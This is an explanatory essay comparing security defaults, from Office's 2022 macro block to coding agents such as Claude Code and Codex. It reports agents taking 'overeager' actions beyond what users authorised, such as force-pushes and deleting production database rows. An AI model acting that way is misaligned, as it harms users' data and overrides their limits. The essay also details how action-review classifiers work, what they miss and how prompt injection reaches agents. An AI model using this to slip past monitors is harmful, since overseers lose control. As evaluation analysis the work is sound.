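The block depends on where a file came from. Suppose Holly downloads `references.docm`, a Word document with a macro, and opens it for the first time. In the subscription version of Office, the following happens:

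1. When the browser saves the file, Windows attaches the Mark of the Web, a small piece of data that records the file's origin. It contains a number for the security zone, and 3 means the internet.
2. When Holly opens the file, Word checks whether it is in a Trusted Location, a folder that she or an administrator has exempted. If so, the macro runs.
3. Word then checks whether the macro has a valid signature from a publisher that her computer trusts. If so, the macro runs.
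4. If an administrator has set a policy on macros, Word follows it.
5. Without a policy, Word checks whether she clicked Enable Content for this file before the new default arrived. If so, the macro still runs.
6. Otherwise, Word blocks the macro and displays a security warning with a Learn More button but no Enable Content button.

Only the last step, the 2022 block, is new, and it changed what happens when nobody has made a choice. Microsoft's guide rated a company that had left the 2016 policy unset as "not protected" before 2022 and "protected" afterwards.

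On a machine without a policy, the block is much harder to get past than the old bar, but Holly can still run the macro. She has to find the file in its folder, right-click it, choose Properties and tick Unblock, which removes the Mark of the Web. She doesn't need an administrator's permission. An attacker can ask her to do all this, but the request is longer and stranger than "click Enable Content", and she has already seen a warning that Microsoft considers the source untrusted. Computer Weekly describes the result as extra barriers to being fooled, which seems accurate.

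Some files never get the mark. Windows can store it only on disks that use the NTFS file system, so a file saved to a FAT32 USB stick doesn't have it. Files also lack the mark if they are synced from Microsoft's online storage service, OneDrive, or opened from its document-sharing service for companies, SharePoint, with the Open in Desktop App command. Companies can also list websites or network folders as trusted. Microsoft warns them to control who can save files there, since anyone who can add a document can add a macro.

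These exceptions let companies keep using macros they depend on. They also mean that the block relies on Windows and other programs labelling files correctly, and attackers soon exploited that.

### Attackers moved to other kinds of file

The best-known figures come from *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) by Proofpoint, an email security company, which counted campaigns that its researchers had examined by hand. The use of attachments with VBA macros or XL4 macros, an older type found only in Excel, fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. For VBA alone, Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns in October and just over 21 in June.

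Over the same months, campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container file, such as a ZIP or RAR archive or an ISO disk image, holds other files. When Holly downloads one, Windows marks the container as coming from the internet, but the document inside might not get the mark. Without the mark, Word would treat the document like a local file and offer the old Enable Content button.

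Attackers could also leave out the macro and put an ordinary program in the container, or a shortcut that starts one when the user clicks it. Campaigns using shortcuts rose by 1,675% from October 2021, though probably from a very low base. The criminals behind the Emotet and QBot malware used them, as did state-backed groups from Russia and North Korea, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022). Around the end of 2022, some attackers turned to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, whose files could carry a script that ran when the reader double-clicked it.

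Attackers did not return to macros in the following months. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that macro campaigns fell by nearly 66% in 2022 and had "barely made an appearance" so far in 2023. The October-to-June count is a separate comparison with a matching percentage.

All these figures count campaigns, which can differ enormously in size, and they cover only the email one company sees. They don't measure how many people opened an attachment or lost data. Macro attacks could therefore have nearly disappeared while the total harm from email attachments fell much less, or not at all.

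### How much of the decline the block caused

Proofpoint says the change in attackers' behaviour was "largely driven by Microsoft blocking macros by default". The dates complicate that claim, because Proofpoint's first count ended in June 2022, before the lasting rollout to the Current Channel began. By then, users on the preview channel had the block, as did some others who received it before the July pause, but many companies would not get it until October or January. Most of the 66% decline therefore happened while VBA macros from the internet still worked on many machines.

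Attackers may have moved away from macros because they expected the block. Microsoft had announced it in February, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are slowly abandoning malicious macros* traces the start of the decline to that announcement. A criminal group that depends on email attachments has good reason to test a replacement before its usual method fails. Proofpoint found that groups copied one another's techniques within weeks or months, so a few groups switching early could have changed the totals quickly.

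The monthly figures only partly fit this explanation. VBA campaigns rose slightly in March and April, after the announcement, and fell again in May and June. Proofpoint attributes that rise to several groups. XL4 campaigns also jumped in March, probably because the group behind Emotet became more active, which suggests how much one large group can change the count. Some attackers had also changed methods before February. Of the 15 groups that Proofpoint saw using ISO files, more than half started after January 2022, so as many as seven started earlier.

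Another Microsoft change could explain some of the fall. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022) notes that Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would turn off XL4 macros by default, and did so in January 2022. The announcement came in the month Proofpoint's first count began, and the change took effect during that count. It may account for part of the combined 66% fall, but it doesn't directly explain why VBA campaigns fell by about 70%.

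The file types attackers chose are better evidence that the VBA block mattered. A document delivered in a container can lose the mark that the block depends on, and shortcuts avoid macros altogether. This isn't conclusive, because containers can also help malware get past email filters. But if attackers had left macros for a temporary reason, they could have gone back, and the 2023 figures show that few did. Microsoft's changes probably caused much of the shift, first through the announcements and later through the block itself. The size of the effect remains uncertain because there is no comparison group of Office users whom the changes didn't affect.

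### Why it took 27 years, and what stayed the same

The Concept macro virus began to spread in July 1995, 27 years before Microsoft began the lasting rollout of the block to ordinary subscribers in July 2022. The delay was 23 years counting from Melissa, which did more obvious harm. For the last six of those years, Microsoft had already been selling companies a feature that could block macros by origin.

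Microsoft only partly explained why it acted in 2022. TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* reports that Eickmeyer's post called it a challenging time for software security and mentioned remote work and the move to cloud services. According to a copy of *Helping users stay safe* (2022), the post also quotes a warning that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, were "crippling governments and businesses". Microsoft's guide says that attackers commonly used macros to install malware and ransomware.

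These reasons explain why Microsoft wanted a safer default, but most of them aren't specific to 2022. Macros already dominated attacks on Office in 2016, according to Microsoft's own figures. In its statements, Microsoft doesn't explain why it was willing to break customers' documents in 2022 when it apparently hadn't been before. The disruption was still substantial, since Microsoft told companies to find out which departments used macros before the change arrived, and complaints stopped the rollout for several weeks.

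The block reduced the number of macros that run by changing the default for files from the internet, but a macro that does run still has the user's full authority. If Holly unblocks `references.docm`, its macro can read her private key, delete her thesis and contact a distant server, just as an AutoOpen macro could in 1995. The same is true of a macro from a trusted publisher or folder. User Account Control, by contrast, at least withheld administrator rights from everyday programs.

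## Claude Code, from approval prompts to automatic review

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, released its coding agent Claude Code in 2025. The agent runs mainly in a terminal, where it reads and edits a project's files and runs shell commands under the user's account. At first it asked for approval before changing a file or running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default. In this mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions and the user sees few prompts. Both defaults control which actions run, but neither restricts what a command can access once it is running.

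### Approval prompts and the ways around them

In the original default, which Anthropic now calls Manual mode, the agent can read files in the project without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes this default as "purposefully conservative", since every file write and shell command needs approval. Suppose Holly asks the agent to convert her thesis to a journal's format. It proposes to install a converter, run it, correct the bibliography and run the converter again, and she has to approve each step. If she goes to lunch after approving the first step, the agent can't start the second until she returns.

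Holly can choose "don't ask again" at a prompt, which saves an allow rule for commands of that kind. She can also start the program with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns on bypass mode. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in bypass mode with root privileges outside a recognised sandbox, but Holly can use it in her ordinary account after accepting a one-time warning.

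Even bypass mode keeps a few checks. For example, it still prompts the user before running a command it recognises as deleting the home directory. By November 2026, users could remove that prompt too, with the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.

In October 2025, Anthropic added an optional sandbox in which Claude Code can run shell commands without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut approval prompts by 84%. Unlike an allow rule, the sandbox also reduces the harm that an unreviewed command can do.

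Anthropic left the sandbox off by default, whereas OpenAI's competing agent Codex starts in one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the drawback of sandboxing is maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation. Lampson made a similar concession about confined programs in 1973. By default, Claude Code can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox. The retry needs no prompt in bypass mode or when an allow rule matches. A stricter setting turns off all retries outside the sandbox.

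### What users allowed before the default changed

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give agents. New users of Claude Code ran about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approve, and experienced users ran over 40% that way. Auto mode didn't exist yet, so these users weren't relying on its classifier.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They may have been replacing advance approval with supervision during the work. Supervision can be a sensible way to catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it's little use against a single command that deletes a folder in a second.

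Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives more detailed figures for June 2026. The two sets of figures count different things.

| Finding | Share of what | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% with full auto-approve for new users, over 40% for experienced ones | Sessions, grouped by the user's experience | Whether individuals changed, or cautious people stopped using the product |
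| 49.5% had created a shell allow rule | Active command-line users | What counts as active |
| 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter | Active users, or only those with rules | Which of the two |
| 62% had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | "Users" | Whether they did so once or habitually |
| 25% started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions | How many people this represents, and how many worked in containers |

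An interpreter is a program, such as Python, that runs whatever code it receives. A rule that allows every `python` command therefore lets the agent run any code it can write. Anthropic says such rules are essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command.

The third row can be read in two very different ways. If the percentages refer to all active command-line users, 48% had a rule that allowed arbitrary code, and nearly everyone with a rule had made a very broad one. If they refer only to people with rules, about 24% of active users had a rule that allowed arbitrary code. Anthropic's wording fits the first reading slightly better but doesn't settle the question. Anthropic also says "that share" was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, but doesn't make clear which share it means.

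The 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode can't be compared directly with the 40% from February, which covered only experienced users. A few heavy users could also account for many of the sessions. Still, under either interpretation of the allow rules, a substantial minority of users had let the agent run any code without asking.

### How auto mode reviews an action

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts actions into tiers so that the classifier, the model that replaces the human reviewer, doesn't have to examine everything. Anthropic's November documentation gives roughly this order:

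1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules. A matching deny rule blocks the action, a narrow allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule brings up a prompt.
2. Without a matching rule, it lets the agent read files and edit files in the project. The first read outside the project prompts the user.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
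4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and tries another approach or asks the user.

Edits to some sensitive files, including shell startup files and Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project. A project's settings file can't turn on auto mode or bypass mode, so downloading somebody's project can't by itself turn them on for Holly. The Melissa virus, by contrast, could lower Word's macro security for later documents.

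The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the model reasons through the same material before deciding. This saves time because most actions pass the first stage. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and by November it usually ran on Sonnet 5.

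The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or any text the agent has read from files and web pages. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approving an action. It removes the text from files and web pages to keep out prompt injection.

When the agent reads the bibliography that tells it to upload Holly's private key, a separate detector scans the file and may add a warning. If the agent proposes the upload anyway, the classifier receives the request to format a thesis and the command that would send a private key to a stranger. It can block the command without having read the bibliography. `CLAUDE.md` is the one file that gets through the filter to the classifier. It holds a project's standing instructions, and in a downloaded project a stranger may have written it.

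Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this design. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, such as those for every shell command or every `python` command, and restores them when the user leaves. For someone with such a rule, auto mode adds a check that Manual mode lacked. Narrow rules stay in force. If one allows the command that runs a project's tests, the classifier doesn't review that command, even if somebody has since changed the test files.

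After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. If the classifier returns no result, Claude Code blocks the action, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic published three tests alongside the design. The first used 10,000 real tool calls by its employees to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless actions. The second used 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third used 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

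| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier's final error rates mean it would miss about two of them and block about 40 harmless actions. A false alarm usually does little harm because the agent can try something else, but a missed deletion may be permanent.

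The 17% is based on just 52 cases, about nine of which were misses, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project). The agent then tried to force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history, and the classifier treated the vague request as permission. Such errors are hard to fix because people give agents vague instructions and expect them to fill in the steps. Anthropic reported that it tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but each change did more harm than good.

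Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who used bypass mode, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In March it was offering auto mode mainly to bypass users.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Claude's Team plan. It reached the individual Pro plan in the week covered by Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), and by 10 July every user could choose it. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The announcement's title also names the Ultra plan.

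Anthropic's business customers got the new default later. The table compares the late September and late November versions of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation.

| How a person uses Claude Code | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max or Team plan, in a terminal or the VS Code editor | Auto | Auto |
| Enterprise plan or API key | Manual | Auto |
| Through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud | Manual | Auto |
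| Organisation with the configuration for HIPAA, a US health-privacy law | Not listed | Manual |
| Unattended runs through `claude -p` or the Agent SDK | Manual | Manual |

The November defaults require version 2.1.283 or later and a model that supports auto mode. In unattended runs in Manual mode, Claude Code refuses anything that needs approval unless the user has arranged for it in advance. On 22 October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

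These entries may soon be out of date. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that interfaces and plan entitlements change weekly. Soldani checked version 2.1.241 on 23 August and version 2.1.322 on 12 November.

People who had already chosen a starting mode kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra text that the classifier processes. Anthropic had commercial reasons to change the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, though early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

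### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March, Anthropic argued that the old prompts had become a weak check because users approved 93% of them. By August the figure was 97%, and Anthropic suggested that many people were approving by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate doesn't prove it, just as Vista's 89% rate didn't.

Suppose Claude Code shows two people 1,000 prompts each, and 10 of the proposed actions in each set are dangerous. Holly reads every prompt. She refuses all 10 dangerous actions and another 20 that are harmless but not what she wanted, such as reformatting a chapter she has finished. Her colleague reads none of them and refuses 3% at random.

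| Reviewer | Dangerous actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holly | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Her colleague, on average | 0.3 of 10 | 29.7 of 990 | 97% |

Holly correctly identifies every dangerous action and her colleague catches almost none, yet they have the same approval rate. If Holly had refused only the dangerous actions, her rate would have been higher, at 99%.

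The approval rate would be more informative if Anthropic also gave the share of actions that were dangerous. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, for example, anyone who approved 970 must have approved at least 70 dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case a high approval rate would be normal.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests, which shows they're willing to say no. But users can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so a higher rejection rate for plans is natural even if they read both equally carefully.

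Asking people how they work gives better evidence of approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, sometimes because they were in a hurry. If that's common, a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue more than trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on auto-approve. In 31, the user had approved a command without enough information to judge it, such as a short command that ran a script containing the harmful code. Even a careful user could have approved some of these commands. The reports can't show whether auto-approve makes damage more likely without data on how often people use it, but they show that both auto-approve and manual approval have failed in practice.

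### The test with a planted command

An experiment can avoid the problem with approval rates by planting an action known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if they approved it.

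The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed, so both reviews together would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone.

The testers also became less careful with repetition. They refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' drop is much stronger evidence of habituation than the 97% approval rate, because a careful reviewer should have refused the planted commands whenever they appeared.

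The result may not apply to ordinary users. The testers had no files of their own at risk and may have wanted to finish quickly, while Holly has years of work on her machine. On the other hand, the testers could have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation, and people who use an agent daily see far more than 50 prompts.

The planted command may also have favoured the classifier, because it was clearly dangerous and presumably had little to do with the task, a mismatch that auto mode checks for. Real overeager actions tend to look like reasonable steps towards what the user wants, and in March the classifier missed 17% of them. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the study compares only how well the testers and the classifier caught danger. The results don't give a rate for real projects, but the gap of 75 percentage points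 is too large to dismiss.

### Flagged sessions and commissioned attacks

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

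These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so a difference in flagging rates could reverse the result. If the safety systems flagged one in every 1,000 manual sessions and three in every 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in about 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Users also chose their own modes, so people with riskier work may have preferred Manual mode. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it's much weaker evidence than the experiment.

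Two outside organisations attacked auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld. On the withheld set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

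The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. The result reflects the models more than auto mode, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran in bypass mode. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older Claude model.

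Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He had predicted a disaster involving coding agents for 2026 and wrote that he would love to be proved wrong.

### Independent tests

The first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), came less than two weeks after its release. It gave Claude Code requests that left the target or scope of an action ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project. Auto mode lets such edits run without consulting the classifier, so every dangerous one got through. BestHub concludes that auto mode missed a high proportion of dangerous actions overall.

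Anthropic skips these edits because developers can review them through version control, which records earlier versions of a project's files. That is reasonable for source code already saved there, but it doesn't help if Holly's only copy of her interview notes is in the folder and was never put under version control. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests and an early version of auto mode, so its results don't contradict the lower miss rate in Anthropic's own sample.

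In October, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness in a larger test, *Shall We Approve?*. They ran auto mode on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, had 682 development requests, each of which could lead to harm such as a leaked password or deleted data. The second, YoloFS-Ext, had 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each dangerous task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

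With auto mode, 14.8% of the SABER tasks and 62.7% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm. The classifier wasn't overcautious, since it blocked a needed command in only 3.9% of the safe twins, but it mostly couldn't distinguish the dangerous tasks from their safe twins. For instance, `make clean` deletes whatever the project's files specify, which may be temporary output in one project and source code in another. An approval prompt would have shown Holly the same uninformative command.

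Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, and kept the rest of the set-up the same. Caper runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and records what the command does, and a model reviews the record. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext. Caper combines a gate with temporary confinement, and the gate works better because the reviewing model has a record of the command's effects.

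The test used the official Claude Code program, but with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these percentages don't describe what Claude users experience. Anthropic's models might have done better or worse. The tasks were also designed to cause trouble, each ran only once, and the team was promoting its own system. But the main weakness doesn't depend on the choice of model, because a classifier can't evaluate code that isn't in its input.

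### The three questions for Claude Code

In 2025, Claude Code as installed could do anything the user's account could do, and it still can. The sandbox remains optional, so an approved command runs with full user authority in both Manual mode and auto mode.

The agent can now do considerably more without asking. Under the 2025 default, it could read project files and run commands that change nothing. A new user's agent can now also edit most files in the project and run any command that the classifier accepts. By default, the classifier accepts installing a project's declared dependencies, uploading changes to most branches of the current repository, and sending a stored password to the service it belongs to. It is supposed to block force-pushes, mass deletion in online storage, and sending secrets elsewhere. Claude Code still asks Holly before the agent's file tools first read something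 outside the project, but if she chooses to keep allowing this, it doesn't ask again.

The detailed figures on what users allow after some months all predate the new default. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had a shell allow rule, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Auto mode could reduce this drift towards broad permissions, because it suspends the broadest rules and gives people less reason to bypass every check. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted it partly because engineers tired of prompts were moving towards bypass mode. But for someone who used to read every prompt, auto mode removes a human check.

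Some experienced users restore that check for sensitive work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and verifies each command himself when he works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches to manual review before Claude comments on a colleague's code. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting auto mode, so they may be more careful than most.

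## Codex, OpenCode, Pi and other coding agents with different defaults

Claude Code's competitors do similar work for similar users, but their vendors disagree about what an agent should be able to do by default. OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox. OpenCode, an open-source agent, edits files and runs commands in the project without asking. Pi, also open source, runs its tools with all of the user's permissions and has no sandbox of its own. The vendors agree more about auto-approve, which users of most agents still have to switch on themselves.

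### What a new user gets

The table gives the defaults of seven agents. The Codex entry follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in June 2026. The entries for Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Hermes and Pi come from Barbaste and colleagues, who read the source code of the July versions. The evidence on GitHub Copilot and Cursor is thinner and comes from *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), a study of 40 harnesses by Zhu, Huang and colleagues that used material collected up to 31 August.

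| Agent | As of | Confinement on the user's machine | Checks on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | June 2026 | Sandbox on, no network, writing only in the project and temporary folders | Asks before leaving the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | July 2026 | Sandbox built in, starting state unclear | Default mode asks for approval of tool calls |
| OpenCode | July 2026 | None | Asks about files outside the project, `.env` files (which often hold passwords) and apparent endless loops |
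| Hermes | July 2026 | None, unless the user runs commands in a container or on another machine | Compares commands with 47 dangerous patterns |
| Pi | July 2026 | None | None on its built-in tools |
| GitHub Copilot | August 2026 | Path limits that users can't switch off | Has approval prompts, starting state unclear |
| Cursor | August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

Suppose Holly starts Codex in her thesis folder. If the folder is under version control, Codex recommends a preset that lets it edit files and run commands there without asking. Otherwise, it recommends read-only mode, in which it needs her approval for every edit and command. Claude Code's auto mode treats edits to project files the same way whether or not the folder is under version control, so Codex protects her better if the folder holds the only copy of her interview notes.

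With the first preset, Codex can run a converter on the thesis, but the operating system stops the converter from changing files elsewhere in Holly's account. If the converter tries to download a font, the download fails and Codex has to ask her to allow it. Codex also keeps the project's version history and its own settings folder read-only, so a command in the sandbox can't rewrite the settings that limit it. Web searches return stored copies of pages by default, so instructions newly planted on a live page are less likely to reach Codex.

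The sandbox restricts reading much less. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a command in Codex's standard sandbox can still read most files, so a malicious converter could open Holly's private key. The converter couldn't send the key anywhere itself, because it has no network access. But if it printed the key, the text could go to OpenAI's servers with the rest of the command's output. The default grants much less than full user authority, but it doesn't achieve least privilege.

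OpenCode has no operating-system sandbox and relies on a gate. The gate parses each shell command to find the files it names, and prompts Holly if any are outside the project. Its allow rules are fairly narrow. If she chooses "always allow" for a `git commit` command, the rule covers further commits but not other `git` commands. The gate doesn't protect her key when a command runs a project script that opens it, because the key's location doesn't appear in the command.

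OpenCode also saves a snapshot of the project as it works, so Holly can undo its changes. She could restore a deleted chapter, but she couldn't retrieve a password that had already been sent off the machine. The default may change, because Barbaste and colleagues found a second permission engine in the source code that denies actions unless a rule allows them.

Pi's developers argue against a built-in sandbox, saying that a partial one inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". User Account Control gives this argument some support, since its prompts looked like a barrier to malware although Microsoft said they weren't a security boundary. But the argument is about weak sandboxes, and Codex's is much stronger because the operating system enforces it. Pi's users can add similar confinement through extensions, one of which runs tools in a small virtual machine,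 but a new user doesn't have them. Pi's one built-in check is that it loads a project's extensions and settings only if the user trusts the folder.

Hermes lets the user choose where commands run. It checks them against its list of dangerous patterns when they run on the user's own machine or in a container that shares a folder with that machine, where a mistake would do the most damage. It skips the check in other containers. Gemini CLI takes a smaller precaution. Before it runs a command, it removes environment variables that look like passwords or access tokens, which a shell would normally copy to every program it starts.

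Product size doesn't explain these differences. Hermes and OpenCode are among the largest systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, with roughly 642,000 and 578,000 lines of code, and neither has its own operating-system isolation. A sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows takes thousands of lines to build, and some developers have preferred to put that effort elsewhere. Hermes, for example, scans project instructions for prompt injection and doesn't load any file it flags.

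### Skipping prompts and dropping the sandbox

People often use "YOLO mode" or "full auto" for any setting that stops an agent from asking, but the agent may or may not still be sandboxed. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) distinguishes the permission layer, which gates actions, from the sandbox. Codex users can switch off either one.

| | Sandbox on | Sandbox off |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on | Codex by default | Claude Code in Manual mode, by default |
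| Prompts off | Codex with `--ask-for-approval never` | Codex with `--yolo`, or Claude Code in bypass mode |

If Holly chooses `--ask-for-approval never` and keeps the sandbox, Codex can still damage her thesis folder without asking her first, but it can't delete the photographs elsewhere in her account. When a task needs the network, Codex does what it can without it. With `--yolo` (`--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` in full), Codex can delete the photographs and upload the key. The flag also switches Codex's web search to live pages by default, which exposes Holly to more text from strangers while removing her protection against it.

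Dropping the sandbox can be reasonable if something else confines the agent. Codex's sandbox sometimes fails inside a container because the container blocks system features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests giving Codex full access within the container. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login, so OpenAI recommends this only for trusted projects.

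OpenAI doesn't let its own staff run Codex with full access. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, they can use only the read-only mode or the mode that allows writing in chosen folders. The company also limits which websites Codex can reach and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This policy is for employees, and individual customers can still choose `--yolo`.

### Auto-approve from 2023 to 2026

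Coding agents have had auto-approve options from the start. Aider, which appeared in May 2023, has an option that answers yes to all of its questions. Open Interpreter, from July 2023, asked before running code unless the user passed `-y`. Neither program confined the code it ran on the user's machine, so turning off the questions removed the only barrier. Around the end of 2024, Cursor had a "YOLO mode" that let its agent run terminal commands without asking.

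Codex, released in April 2025, offered three presets, suggest, auto-edit and full-auto. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) maps them to the separate sandbox and approval settings that replaced them around mid-2025. Suggest was read-only. Auto-edit and full-auto both kept a sandbox around the project but differed in whether Codex could ask to go beyond it. Even the most permissive preset therefore gave the agent much less authority than Open Interpreter had with `-y`.

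The old name, `--full-auto`, caused confusion. In one place Vaughan equates it with never asking, and in another with asking on request. By June 2026, OpenAI had deprecated the flag for unattended runs. Other developers have also chosen plainer names. Mistral Vibe, for example, renamed its `auto_approve` setting `bypass_tool_permissions`, which makes it clearer what users are giving up.

The main addition of 2026 was a model that reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, and OpenAI followed in April with a reviewer for Codex. Hermes also has an optional model check, credited in its code to Codex's version. The products are becoming more alike in who reviews an action, but their sandbox defaults still differ widely.

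### Codex's approval reviewer

Before April, Codex users chose mainly between frequent approval prompts and full access, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The post, on OpenAI's alignment blog, presents automatic review as an alternative for people who would otherwise give up oversight to avoid interruptions. Automatic review is optional, and Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default.

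OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The process works as follows:

1. Codex works inside the sandbox, and actions that the sandbox allows run without review.
2. When an action would cross the boundary, for example by using the network or editing a file elsewhere, Codex asks for approval.
3. A second agent receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session. It can also look at files if it needs more information, though it rarely does.
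4. If it approves, the action runs. If it refuses, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route.
5. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn, Codex stops the turn.

If the reviewer times out or fails, the action doesn't run. Holly can overrule a refusal for one retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse again.

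Codex's reviewer has a narrower job than the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which has to judge most shell commands because no sandbox confines them by default. The reviewer doesn't see a bad command that runs inside Codex's sandbox, but the damage is mostly limited to the project. The reviewer also gets relevant tool output, which may help it understand a command better but can include text written by strangers. Anthropic keeps such text away from its classifier.

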